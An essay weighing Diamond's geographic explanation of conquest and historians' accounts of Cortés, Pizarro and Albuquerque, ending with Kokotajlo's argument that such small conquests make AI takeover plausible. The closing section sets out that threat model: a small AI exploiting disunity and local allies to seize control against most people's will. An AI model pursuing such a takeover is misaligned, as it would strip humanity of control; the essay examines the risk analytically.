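# Guns, Germs, and Steel and the Conquistadors as Precedents for AI Takeover

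## Diamond's explanation from geography and its critics

In his Pulitzer Prize-winning *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the American biologist Jared Diamond tries to explain why, over the last 13,000 years, the peoples of some continents came to conquer the peoples of others. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the book because it deals with cases in which a small party overcame a far larger society, and they want to know what sort of lead made that possible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests in a 2020 post that a small group with an advantage could do something similar again. The source of the conquerors' lead matters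 to his argument because an advantage that took a continent ten thousand years to build up is harder to repeat than one that a few captains improvised on the spot.

### Yali's question and Cajamarca

Diamond traces the book to a walk on a New Guinea beach in July 1972, when a local politician named Yali asked him why white people had developed so much "cargo" (the local word for manufactured goods, from steel axes to umbrellas) while black people had so little of their own. Diamond thought New Guineans were at least as clever as Europeans, so he looked for an answer outside the people themselves and worked backwards. By 1500 some empires had steel and others had stone, which largely explains who conquered whom afterwards. But in 11,000 BC everyone still hunted and gathered, so he had to explain why farming, metalworking and states developed at such different speeds on different continents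 between those dates.

To show where those different speeds led, Diamond turns to the Peruvian highland town of Cajamarca, where the Spaniard Francisco Pizarro met the Inca emperor Atahualpa on November 16, 1532. By his account, Pizarro had 168 soldiers and no knowledge of the country, and the nearest other Spaniards were in Panama, 1,000 miles to the north. Atahualpa had just won a war and was surrounded by an army of 80,000. Pizarro captured Atahualpa within minutes of first seeing him, held him for eight months, collected a ransom of enough gold to fill a room 22 feet by 17 to a height of over 8 feet, and then executed him anyway. Atahualpa's subjects obeyed the orders he gave from captivity, so Spanish parties could explore the empire unmolested while Pizarro sent to Panama for more men. Diamond thinks the Spaniards' weapons would have brought them victory eventually even without the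 capture, but that it made the conquest quicker and far easier.

The Spaniards had steel swords and guns, horses, diseases to which they had some resistance, ocean-going ships, a centralised state behind them, and writing. Diamond calls these the *proximate causes* of conquest, meaning the immediate means by which one side beat the other. Historians dispute how much each of them mattered in the campaigns, and how much the Spaniards owed to native allies. The proximate causes do not explain why Atahualpa did not sail to Spain and capture King Charles. Diamond looks for *ultimate causes* to explain this, meaning the conditions that led one side to have the swords, ships and germs when the other did not.

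### From wild grasses to empires

Diamond's chain of causes begins with wild species. Where people had many plants and animals worth domesticating and could easily pass them on to neighbours, they built up food surpluses. These surpluses fed large settled populations with rulers and specialists, and those populations produced the weapons, writing and epidemics.

Few wild plants are worth farming. The best candidates among grasses have big seeds, and Diamond counts 32 of the world's 56 largest-seeded wild grasses in the Mediterranean zone of western Eurasia. The Fertile Crescent, an arc of land in the Near East, had wheat, barley, peas, lentils and chickpeas, and people there were farming by about 8500 BC. In what is now the eastern United States, the first local crops were plants such as maygrass, knotweed and goosefoot, and farming began some 6,000 years later. Diamond does not attribute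 this difference to the people. North America's wild apples were as good as Eurasia's, yet nobody there had domesticated them when Europeans arrived. But Eurasian farmers had also needed about 8,000 years to get from their first crops to growing apples on a large scale, because apple trees require grafting.

The imbalance is starker for animals. Of the world's 148 species of big plant-eating land mammal, people domesticated 14, 13 from Eurasia and North Africa and one, the ancestor of the llama and alpaca, from the Andes. Sub-Saharan Africa had 51 of the 148 species, but people there domesticated none. Diamond explains this by what he calls the Anna Karenina principle, that a species can be domesticated only if it meets every one of several requirements. It must be easy to feed, grow fast, breed in captivity, have a tolerable temper, not panic easily, and live in herds with a hierarchy that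 a human can take over. The Americas and Australia had fewer candidates because most of their large mammals died out around the end of the last Ice Age, possibly because people hunted them.

Diamond's *axis hypothesis* holds that crops and inventions spread more easily east to west than north to south, because places on the same latitude have the same day length and roughly the same climate. Eurasia's long axis runs east to west, while those of Africa and the Americas run north to south. The Americas stretch 9,000 miles from north to south but are at most 3,000 miles across, narrowing to 40 miles at Panama. So wheat and barley spread across Eurasia from the Atlantic to the Pacific, while Mexican writing never reached the Andes. Pottery appeared in the Sahel, just south of the Sahara, at least as early as in western Europe, but didn't reach the southern tip of Africa until about AD 1.

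Surpluses matter because they feed people who do not farm. The Aztec Empire collected 7,000 tons of maize, 4,000 tons of beans and two million cotton cloaks a year in tribute, which could support soldiers, smiths and officials. Diamond's clearest example is a Polynesian people that split into two groups, the Moriori and the Maori. The Moriori lived by hunting and gathering on the small, cold Chatham Islands, numbered about 2,000 and renounced war. The Maori in the warmer north of New Zealand farmed, numbered more than 100,000 and fought one another constantly. In 1835, some 900 Maori sailed to the Chathams and killed or enslaved the Moriori.

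Dense populations that lived among livestock also gave rise to *crowd diseases*, infections such as smallpox and measles that need a large population to keep spreading. Diamond traces these diseases to the germs of domestic animals. Farmers and herders caught them first and acquired some resistance over many generations. Peoples first exposed to them later had none, and Diamond estimates that such epidemics killed up to 99 per cent of a population. Outside the Americas and Australia, disease could instead hinder Europeans. Malaria and yellow fever did much to delay their partition of Africa, which began nearly 400 years after that of the Americas.

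Metalworking, writing and states come last in Diamond's causal chain. He reasons that a larger population has more inventors and more rival societies to learn from or be beaten by. In 1990 Eurasia and North Africa had nearly six times the population of the Americas and 230 times that of Australia. Andean smiths were only beginning to mass-produce bronze tools in the centuries before 1500, more than 4,000 years behind parts of Eurasia. Diamond acknowledges that these developments do not always arrive together. The Incas ran an empire without writing, and the Aztecs had writing but few epidemic diseases. The Mtetwa, one of dozens of Zulu chiefdoms in southern Africa, had no advantage in weapons, writing or germs, but defeated the others with better government and a stronger ideology. The resulting state conquered much of the region.

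### Determinism and culture

The geographer James Blaut (1999), in *Environmentalism and Eurocentrism*, attacked nearly every step of Diamond's argument. He charged Diamond with *environmental determinism*, the view that physical surroundings fix the course of societies and leave little to culture, politics or choice. He also saw this view as an old habit of European writers. He argued that they had credited their supremacy to God and later to race, and relied more heavily on climate and coastlines when both explanations fell out of favour.

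Some of his factual complaints are fair. Archaeologists have dug far more in the Near East than in New Guinea or tropical Asia, and humid soils preserve remains badly, so the early dates for the Fertile Crescent may partly reflect where people have looked and what has survived. Diamond himself has New Guineans farming by 7000 BC, only 1,500 years after the Fertile Crescent. Diamond also partly concedes the point, writing that six of his nine possible birthplaces of farming have too few securely dated sites to be certain that they started later.

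Other complaints are weaker. Diamond says the Cape of Good Hope had no farming because its winter rains did not suit the tropical crops of the Bantu-speaking farmers to the north. Blaut answers that the Khoi herders of the Cape knew about farming and chose to keep herding. But he says they chose this because nearly all their land was too dry for crops, which is also an environmental explanation. On animals, Blaut allows that Diamond is on "somewhat firmer ground" but calls the reasoning circular, since the only proof that a species was unsuitable is that nobody domesticated it. Diamond does have independent evidence, because professional breeders in the 19th and 20th centuries worked on eland, elk, moose, musk ox, zebra and bison, and none of these became an animal that many ranchers wanted to keep.

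Blaut's best alternative explanation is that farming and cities developed late in the Americas because people arrived there late and their populations therefore became dense later. Diamond replies that the newcomers would have multiplied fast enough to make up the time, but Blaut says Diamond has no evidence for that. Both accounts predict the same lag, so it is hard to choose between them from the American record alone.

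Diamond had expected a different objection, that explaining a conquest excuses it. He answers that how people use an explanation is a separate question from whether it is true. *Nobbled Savages* (2005), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, defends him against anthropologists who made a similar complaint. It argues that one can start from unequal endowments and still study how the groups that had more used their advantage for racist ends.

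The dispute over culture has more substance. The world historian William H. McNeill reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* in May 1997, and he and Diamond debated it there in June. Diamond grants that nobody can understand the Second World War without considering the contrasting cultures of Germany, France and their neighbours in the preceding decades. But to understand why Eurasians destroyed Native American societies after 13,000 years of separate development, he says, one has to study the environments in which cultures operate. McNeill replies that humans alter their environment more than any other species, and do so through learned behaviour, which differs between cultures. He says the history of technology is full of people who found ways around natural limits, though many others failed and saw their societies collapse. His argument seems right where people had the materials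 they needed, but it is less clear how any culture could have made up for having no horses.

His son J. R. McNeill, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, agreed more with Diamond. In *The World According to Jared Diamond* (2001) he praises nineteen of the book's twenty chapters, with a few reservations, and accepts the importance of domesticable species, a subject he thinks was new to historians. Diamond had protested that human creativity matters and that geography only gave some societies a better start. McNeill does not believe this disclaimer. He calls the book geographical determinism and "the best entry in that category I have ever seen".

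He doubts more sharply that Eurasia's lead is much of a puzzle. About 80 per cent of humanity has lived there for the past 3,000 years, so one would expect the most formidable societies to be there even if strength were distributed at random. He made this argument at a historians' meeting in January 2000, and Diamond objected vigorously. Diamond's objection has some merit, because the 80 per cent itself needs explaining. By Diamond's figures, Eurasia and North Africa make up only about 46 per cent of the land area of the continents he compares. He uses crops and livestock to explain why so many more people came to live there.

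### Testing the axis and the origin of the diseases

J. R. McNeill finds Diamond's argument about continental axes the least convincing. He accepts that maize moved north from Mexico slowly because it had to adapt to different day lengths. But Shanghai, Lhasa, Delhi, Basra and Marrakesh all lie near thirty degrees north, and their farming conditions have little in common except day length. Cattle spread from south-west Asia to Sweden and South Africa, across very different climates, yet never mattered much in China, which McNeill attributes to Chinese society.

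Two decades later, Chira, Gray and Botero (2024) tested the question statistically in *Geography is not destiny*. They split it into two parts, the first being whether differences in environment slow the spread of culture at all. They took 1,094 mainland societies from a database of ethnographic records, paired each with its 100 nearest neighbours, and checked whether the pairs shared traits such as the main way of getting food, the type of house or the rules of inheritance. For each pair they measured how far temperature and dryness differed, both at the two locations and along the easiest route between them, and how hard the ground was to cross. They accounted for common ancestry, using a family tree of languages, and for borrowing from other nearby societies. Across the 54 traits they could model, neighbours were generally less likely to share a trait when their climates differed or travel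 between them was difficult, and travel mattered more. This supports Diamond's premise, although differences in temperature did not make neighbours less likely to share a major crop.

The team also tested whether Eurasia had lower barriers. They measured barriers from 16 places where people had independently domesticated plants or animals to near neighbours and to societies at least 2,500 kilometres away. If Diamond is right, the barriers should be consistently lower for the Eurasian centres. They were not, and repeating the analysis with reconstructed climates for 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago gave the same result. The Fertile Crescent, Diamond's prime example of a place from which farming spread fast, had stronger barriers than many other centres because it is a river-fed region surrounded by deserts.

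This seriously weakens the hypothesis as Diamond stated it, though the test has gaps. Chira and colleagues measured obstacles rather than how fast any crop moved, and their climate variables leave out day length, the part of the argument that J. R. McNeill found persuasive. They also cite earlier work in which empires tended to extend east to west and languages varied less in that direction. Botero said in UT Austin's *Study Challenges Popular Concept of Spread of Cultural Innovations* that the team does not claim a definitive answer. The claim that Eurasia was one long easy corridor looks wrong, but the narrower claim that crops sensitive to day length were slow to move north and south still stands.

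Diamond's link between livestock and human disease has held up better. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched for traces of microbes in DNA from the teeth and bones of 1,313 people who lived across Eurasia over about 37,000 years. They kept only matches with the chemical damage typical of ancient DNA, and found 3,384 traces of known human pathogens. Mouth bacteria turned up in every period, but diseases that people catch from animals turned up only from about 6,500 years ago. These peaked about 5,000 years ago, when livestock had become widespread and herders were migrating out of the steppe. The team suggests that those migrations may have succeeded partly because the herders carried infections to which they had some immunity, much as European colonists later did in the Americas.

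The timing fits Diamond's explanation, but not perfectly. He dates the first domestic sheep, goats and pigs to about 8000 BC, some 3,500 years before the first detections. Pathogens found in animal remains help fill the gap. The review *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* reports *Brucella*, a bacterium that people catch from livestock, in the remains of an 8,000-year-old sheep. *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA* reports traces of *Salmonella* in animal remains between 4,000 and 8,000 years old, but the traces are too faint to show how they relate to the strains that infect people.

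A larger difficulty is that this evidence largely lacks the diseases that mattered most in the Americas. Measles and influenza are RNA viruses, which the method could not detect. Smallpox was found in a Viking Age individual from Norway, who lived thousands of years after people began keeping herds. Rodents, not cattle, are the usual hosts of plague, one of the most common animal-borne infections in the sample. Sikora and colleagues argue, plausibly, that RNA viruses would have crossed to humans under the same conditions and so at about the same time, but they have directly shown only that living with herds brought more disease to Eurasia. Diamond's further claims, that smallpox and measles themselves came from livestock and that the Americas had few such diseases because they had few herds, need other evidence.

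### Why Europe and not China

Even sympathetic readers disagree with Diamond about why Western Europe rose. The conquistadors came from a part of Eurasia that had not been the leading one for most of history. Diamond puts China ahead of western Eurasia in technology until about 1400. In his last chapter he argues that peninsulas and mountain ranges kept Europe divided into rival states, while China's smoother coast and lower internal barriers let one government rule the whole country. Columbus could take his plan to one patron after another until somebody paid for it, whereas a single imperial command ended China's great ocean voyages in 1433.

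Blaut thinks Diamond gets both the geography and the history wrong. Most of the economic and technical change of the last 500 years took place in northern and western Europe, much of it on a plain that runs from France to Russia, where few borders follow natural barriers. He also argues that China did not stagnate and that Europe did not overtake it until perhaps the later 18th century. J. R. McNeill objects that mountains and coastlines hardly change, so they cannot by themselves explain a lead that lasted a few centuries. He adds that India was divided for most of its history, yet outsiders conquered it repeatedly, and that Europe was also divided in the 7th, 8th and 9th centuries but was far less formidable than it later became.

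A fixed condition such as geography can start to matter when something else changes. A coast full of harbours, for example, is more useful once people can build ships that cross oceans. McNeill allows for this when he says that Europe's rise needs a cluster of causes, some lasting and some not. If so, geography is only one of those causes, and Diamond promises too much in his last chapter. Researchers have since tried to defend the idea with computer simulations, as Inkstick's *States at Dawn Part II* describes. The farmed parts of China are higher and more mountainous than those of Europe, so the modellers asked whether obstacles between fertile regions matter more than rugged land in general. Their model can produce some divided regions, but it remained unclear whether the same rules would work with a more accurate model of the rest of the world.

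Diamond explains well why the people who arrived with horses and steel came from Eurasia, but poorly why they sailed from Spain. He can say even less about the result of any single expedition. In his own comparison, which McNeill repeats, Diamond can predict that between 480 and 520 of the next 1,000 babies born at a Los Angeles hospital will be boys, but he could not have predicted the sex of his own two children. Yet he also maintains that Spanish weapons would have beaten the Incas whatever happened on the day Pizarro met Atahualpa, which is a claim about one war that the history of farming cannot settle.

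## What decided the conquests of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean ports

Historians of the wars mostly attribute the conquests to disease, weapons and native allies. Few rely on only one of these, but they disagree about which the conquerors could have done without, and so about whether Spanish weapons would have beaten the Incas in any case.

Many of the numbers come from the conquerors, who had reasons to understate the help they received and exaggerate the enemy's strength. The traditional account of the Aztec war rests on the letters of the Spanish commander, Hernán Cortés, his soldiers' memoirs, and a history by his former chaplain. In Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the archaeologist David Carballo describes these sources as "Spanish men aggrandizing their own story".

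### The three campaigns

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses. His army changed a good deal before it won, though popular accounts tend to give only these initial numbers. In September he reached the Tlaxcalans, who had an independent state east of the Aztec capital. According to Hassig (2016), the two sides fought for three weeks, and afterwards the Tlaxcalans became his most important allies. In November he entered the capital, the island city of Tenochtitlan. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, puts its population at 150,000 to 200,000. Its people, the Mexica, led an empire of tribute-paying city-states.

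In the usual story, Cortés arrested the emperor Moctezuma a week later and ruled through him for more than five months. The historian Camilla Townsend doubts this in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). Cortés's letter alternates between describing Moctezuma as a prisoner and describing him as in control. During those months Cortés sent no word of his triumph to anyone, although he had men who could build ships. He also had a legal motive for inventing an early surrender. The Spanish king could annex only lands that came to him voluntarily or through a just war, and if Moctezuma had already sworn loyalty, his people's later resistance counted as rebellion. Townsend dates the arrest to April 1520, when a rival Spanish army under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to seize Cortés. If she is right, the 500 Spaniards spent most of that winter as guests who depended on the city for food, rather than ruling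 the empire through a captive emperor.

Cortés defeated Narváez and took over most of his roughly 900 men. But the Mexica rose against the Spaniards and drove them out of Tenochtitlan on the night of 30 June 1520. Townsend puts the dead at 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans, and other estimates are higher. Seven ships with men and supplies arrived in the middle of that year, and three more early in 1521. When Cortés mustered his men on 28 April 1521, he counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and harquebusiers (men with early matchlock guns) and some 700 foot soldiers. He had lost hundreds of men, but he began the final campaign with nearly twice as many soldiers as he had landed with. The siege of Tenochtitlan lasted from late May until 13 August.

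In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had 260 men, 62 of them mounted, before he founded a settlement near the coast and moved inland, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*. He had 168 with him at Cajamarca in 1532. The Incas were a small minority in their own empire, with about 100,000 of them ruling 8 to 10 million people, according to Lakeman (2025) in *Conquest of the Incas*. The war continued after Atahualpa's capture. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as ruler, turned on them and besieged some 190 of them in Cuzco for months. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

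The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who sailed for the Indian Ocean in 1506, targeted ports rather than empires. In 1507 he attacked Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, with about 500 men and half a dozen ships, and forced its ruler to pay tribute. Several of his captains then deserted, which forced him to leave. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, early in 1510, lost it within months to the army of Bijapur, and retook it in November with about 1,500 Portuguese. In August 1511 he captured Malacca, a rich trading city on the Malay Peninsula, with about 1,000 men, including a few hundred from India's Malabar coast. His assault on Aden failed in 1513, and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515.

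### What smallpox did, and when

Smallpox came to Mexico with Narváez's expedition in the spring of 1520 and reached Tenochtitlan that autumn, a few months after the Mexica had expelled the Spaniards. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, within about three months of his taking power. Cortés's allies died too, among them Maxixcatl, a Tlaxcalan ruler who had been central to making the alliance. But most of the Spaniards had some immunity, so their chain of command survived, and Cortés reported that native towns asked him to choose successors for lords who had died. The best argument that disease helped cause the Mexica defeat is that it struck between their greatest victory and the siege of Tenochtitlan, and damaged native governments on both sides while leaving the Spaniards in a position to arbitrate.

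Scholars dispute how many people this first epidemic killed. The friar Motolinía wrote that more than half the population died in most provinces. Modern estimates commonly fall between a quarter and a half. The historian Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that the toll was far lower and that later writers had relied too heavily on Motolinía. Robert McCaa, a historical demographer, replied two years later that sources in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, independently describe a catastrophe. The often-repeated figure of 90 per cent or more describes the decline over the following century, when further epidemics struck, notably in the 1540s and 1570s, and forced labour, resettlement and hunger made them worse. That figure also depends on the size of the population before the conquest. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated that central Mexico had about 25 million people before the conquest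 and about one million by the early 1600s, whereas Ángel Rosenblat estimated that all of Mexico had fewer than 5 million to begin with.

It is less certain when smallpox reached Peru. The Inca emperor Huayna Capac died some years before Pizarro arrived, probably between 1524 and 1528, and many accounts blame smallpox that had spread overland from Spanish settlements. According to Sheppard's *The Inca Civil War*, his elder son Huascar succeeded him in Cuzco while another son, Atahualpa, stayed in Quito. The two then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro reached him. If smallpox killed their father, it also led to the war that left the empire divided when Pizarro arrived. But McCaa and two colleagues argued in 2004 that the evidence for smallpox is weak and that the emperor may have died of something else. There is no reliable figure for how many Andeans died before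 1532. Noble David Cook estimated that the population of what is now Peru fell from about 9 million in 1520 to about 600,000 in 1620.

Disease cannot explain how Cortés fought his way to Tenochtitlan in 1519, because smallpox had not yet reached Mexico. Townsend notes that smallpox was arguably not decisive in the siege of the city either, since it weakened both the Mexica and Cortés's allies. Disease better explains why the Spaniards kept control afterwards, because the populations that might have driven them out continued to shrink.

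### Old weapons in a new place

Guns had little to do with the Spaniards' success. Diamond says that Pizarro had only a dozen, which were hard to load and fire. The historian Matthew Restall, in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), adds that cannon were few and hard to move without roads, that powder got damp in the tropics, and that Europeans had not yet worked out how to keep up continuous fire by shooting in ranks. He says a man with a harquebus was lucky to fire one shot before having to use the gun as a club.

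Restall considers the steel sword more valuable than a horse, a gun and a mastiff combined. It was longer and less brittle than the obsidian-edged weapons of Mexico, and longer and sharper than the clubs and copper-tipped axes of the Andes, so a Spaniard could fight for hours and come away with light wounds. Restall quotes the military historian John Guilmartin, who thought that the other Spanish advantages depended on how well blades worked at close quarters.

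In ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), the military historian Bret Devereaux draws on Guilmartin's study of the Inca war and Wayne Lee's work on native North America, both of which show that the weapons that transformed these wars were often very old ones, such as pikes, horses and metal axes. Devereaux adds dense, disciplined formations to the list. Apart from the ships, much of Eurasia had long had all of this. A Roman legion or a Han Chinese army, some fifteen centuries earlier, would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. On this view, the conquistadors did not need to be especially inventive, or even especially well armed by European standards, to be far ahead of the people they attacked.

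Townsend also gives technology great weight, but she begins with the legend that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. Cortés never wrote that they did. His chaplain, who had never been to the Americas, published the claim in 1552, and the story that Cortés was the returning god Quetzalcoatl took its familiar form only in the 1560s. The sons of Mexica nobles helped compile that story, and they had reason to prefer a tale of fate to one in which their fathers failed to see the danger. Without the legend, the defeat needs another explanation. Townsend thinks historians have avoided the obvious one, Spanish technology, for fear that it would imply the Mexica were less intelligent. She believes Diamond's account of farming removes that fear.

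Her list of relevant technology is longer than Restall's. She considers horses vital, since three of them could turn a desperate fight into a rout, and a few riders could surprise a market and return with food. She adds printed books, which let Europeans learn from earlier voyages, while the Mexica could find out almost nothing about where the Europeans came from. She stresses ships most, because they could keep bringing men and gunpowder. Cortés reported losing his first Spaniard several weeks and numerous battles into his 1521 campaign. He had reasons to exaggerate, but even after a generous correction, the two sides' losses would be very unequal.

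This superiority depended on terrain. Spaniards were nearly invincible in the open but died in large numbers on causeways and in gorges. HistoryNet describes an early clash in which a small party of Tlaxcalans drove back Cortés's horsemen before his infantry and guns arrived. The Mexica made extra-long spears to use against riders and steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them. They once lured two Spanish boats into shallow water and captured them. They also captured a cannon, but sank it in the lake because they knew they had neither the skill nor the powder to use it. They were learning quickly, but two years was too short to start making steel or breeding horses.

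### Who did the fighting

Steel also did not win the siege of Tenochtitlan by itself, because native allies made up nearly all of the attacking army. Restall counts about 1,000 Spaniards at the end of the siege (*The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, Oxford University Press, 2021). Estimates of their native allies run from about 50,000 to 200,000, and New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives 80,000. Spaniards were therefore between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the army. Restall puts their share below 1 per cent, which implies more than 99,000 allies.

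There were between 50 and 200 native attackers for every Spaniard, so even by the lowest estimate the Spaniards were a tiny part of the army and did not beat an empire on their own. New World Encyclopedia puts the defenders at 100,000 to 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been similar in size. All these totals are rough. The upper figure for the defenders exceeds Gardiner's estimate of the city's entire population, although some warriors may have come from elsewhere.

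Many of the attackers were Aztec subjects, and some came from the core of the empire. Tenochtitlan ruled together with Texcoco and Tlacopan. In February 1521, according to UT Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, thousands of warriors from Texcoco and Tlaxcala helped the Spaniards occupy both partner cities. Gardiner traces these defections to the empire's practice of leaving local rulers in place and relying on tribute and the fear of a crushing response. This let the empire hold territory with few resources, but it gave subject peoples little reason to stay loyal once the Mexica looked beatable. Townsend thinks Moctezuma understood this. If he had fought near his capital and failed to win quickly, his subjects would have seen his weakness, so letting the strangers in was safer than fighting them.

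The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for joining Cortés. They had held off Aztec armies for decades, including major attacks in 1503, 1506 and 1517, but had too few warriors to attack Tenochtitlan. Carballo explains in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that they gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge, food and a refuge. In central Mexico a victorious city usually took tribute and left its neighbours to govern themselves, so the Tlaxcalans expected something similar. Instead they got direct Spanish rule, with partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic". Their later histories describe them as loyal from the start, which helped them bargain for privileges, but a map painted by their Otomi neighbours and allies shows horsemen beheading people at the first meeting with the Spanish.

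Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, goes further, arguing that native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a 2004 review in Times Higher Education, complains that he sometimes attacks straw men because earlier historians had already refuted much of what he calls myth, which challenges his novelty more than his facts. Restall also argues that the Spanish conquest started in August 1521 rather than ending then. After the empire collapsed, Texcoco and Tlaxcala were in a better position to take over central Mexico than 1,000 Spaniards were. Campaigns in and around the old empire continued for another 26 years, with native soldiers still outnumbering Spaniards.

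The Spaniards contributed more than their small share of the army suggests. Tlaxcala had had reasons to attack Tenochtitlan for decades, but its warriors besieged the city only after the Spaniards came. Cortés supplied horsemen, crossbows, and the thirteen brigantines that the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* describes as key to Spanish success. The brigantines gave the attackers control of the lake around the city, which had to import food and drinking water. Cortés also gave rival cities a commander who belonged to none of them. But a thousand Spaniards alone would have starved or lost to greater numbers, as Townsend accepts.

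In Peru, too, Pizarro found allies among those who had lost the civil war to Atahualpa and among peoples whom the Incas had conquered. These allies mattered less in the ambush at Cajamarca than in the years of war that followed. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* calls Cajamarca only one piece of a larger conquest, which it attributes to technology, local alliances, disease and the civil war.

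### Portuguese ships and Asian rulers

The Indian Ocean offers a useful comparison because its peoples had lived with the same crowd diseases as Europeans, so smallpox gave Albuquerque no special advantage. Kokotajlo later made this point to a critic, Matthew Barnett. Others in the region also had steel, horses and guns. Albuquerque's clearest advantage was at sea. Devereaux writes that no other ships in the region could match Portuguese warships because local shipbuilders used different methods. From about 1500, the Portuguese used this advantage to take control of much of the commerce by imposing the *cartaz*, a pass that merchants had to buy to trade safely.

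On land they were much weaker. Devereaux says that Europeans often held their early forts in Asia and Africa only because local rulers tolerated them. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the large Asian states before the late 18th century. He says they got by because they deferred to strong rulers, relied on local partners, and focused on the sea, which the rulers of the great land empires cared about much less. Albuquerque's campaigns fit this account well. A Hindu sea captain, Timoji, urged him to attack Goa and helped him do it, and Chinese merchants lent him boats at Malacca.

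Sharman's argument can make the Portuguese look weaker than they were. Malacca's ruler resisted, but Albuquerque took the city from a much larger population and kept it. However, he held a port whose trade he could control from the water, and he did not try to govern the interior. When an army from the interior reached Goa in 1510, he had to retreat to his ships.

### Enough alone or needed together

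Devereaux calls the Old World's victory in the Americas "wildly overdetermined". He thinks any one of disease, steel, horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations would have given an Old World society an advantage that was likely to be overwhelming. Restall holds almost the opposite, that if any one of disease, native disunity or steel had been missing, the expeditions of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed, as most other expeditions did.

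Devereaux and Restall are partly explaining different things. Devereaux asks who would have won in the end, given that more ships could always come, while Restall asks how particular expeditions survived long enough to win. Townsend accepts both accounts. She thinks the Spaniards came close to disaster more than once, and that some later expedition would have succeeded had Cortés failed. That is plausible for Mexico, since ships kept arriving, but it attributes the conquest to Europe's ability to keep sending expeditions after losing several, rather than to 500 men.

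Historians find it harder to agree on why the allies joined and stayed. Townsend attributes the alliances largely to technology. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan towns before the Tlaxcalans made peace, and other towns came over to him as fresh ships arrived. After the Mexica won a battle in June 1521 and captured dozens of Spaniards, tens of thousands of allies went home. According to Cortés, they returned just after a ship had brought powder and crossbows. Restall places their return in July, when hunger and smallpox were wearing down the defenders and the city was close to falling. On that reading, they were backing a likely winner in a war they had their own reasons to fight. The allies could have had both motives, and the surviving accounts do not separate them. *Empires and Indigenes*, which includes Lee's work on North America, discusses military technology and alliances together.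 According to its publisher's summary, many empire builders could not expand at all without native cooperation.

In all three regions the invaders profited from existing rivalries and could retreat to the sea or call for help across it, while their enemies could not strike at Spain or Portugal. The Spaniards eventually ruled whole empires in Mexico and Peru, where people had neither steel nor horses and new diseases kept killing them, but the Portuguese took only harbours around the Indian Ocean, where states had comparable weapons and people already lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. The comparison is imperfect because the Portuguese mainly wanted trade, but it suggests that better ships and local partners were enough to seize a port, though not to conquer the country behind it.

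## The argument from the conquistadors to AI takeover

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the same three campaigns make an *AI takeover* more plausible. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against the will of most people. He thinks the conquests show that a party can take control of a huge region without first being stronger than everyone in it.

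### The view Kokotajlo was answering

Kokotajlo was replying to a view he attributes to Katja Grace and to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. In his summary of that view, a party can take over the world only if it has more power than everyone else combined. It could start with a great deal of power, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. A new AI system in a laboratory has few resources, so it would have to grow, perhaps through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. But people who hold this view expect such an explosion to spread across many places, so that no single system gets far enough ahead.

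Kokotajlo later called a related line of reasoning *the China argument*. It holds that China is far more capable than the most capable human but can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any human to do it. When he reviewed his own post, apparently in December 2021, he wrote that many people he respected thought a hostile AI would need "god-like powers". He thought this was a mistake and that it affected their forecasts. His example was a report by Joe Carlsmith, which gave an AI only a 40 per cent chance of taking over even if it had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage.

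According to the China argument, conquest depends on total capability. By that measure the Aztec Empire should have been safe from Cortés, since it had far more people, food and wealth than his expedition. The opponent also matters, because the same 500 men could not have conquered France. That helps Kokotajlo against the China argument, but it also means he has to show that people facing an AI would be more like the Aztecs than the French.

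### Premises and conclusion

Kokotajlo's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. In the early 1500s, three small Iberian forces quickly conquered large parts of the world, although they had only a minuscule fraction of its resources and power.
2. Their technology and their cunning in strategy and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not that much better.
3. They knew very little about the places they attacked when they began.
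4. They were disunited, and fought and betrayed one another during the conquests.
5. An AI could have a similar edge over the people and the other AI systems around it.

He concludes that it "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think for a small AI to take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances. He also says that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI. He had read only Wikipedia articles when he wrote the post, but he later read three books by historians and decided that his original claims were right.

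Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of picking convenient cases. He had started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that similar conquests would have happened elsewhere at about the same time, and only then found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of before that morning. This makes a coincidence less likely, but because he was searching for a success, it is little evidence of how often small expeditions failed. Restall says that most of them did.

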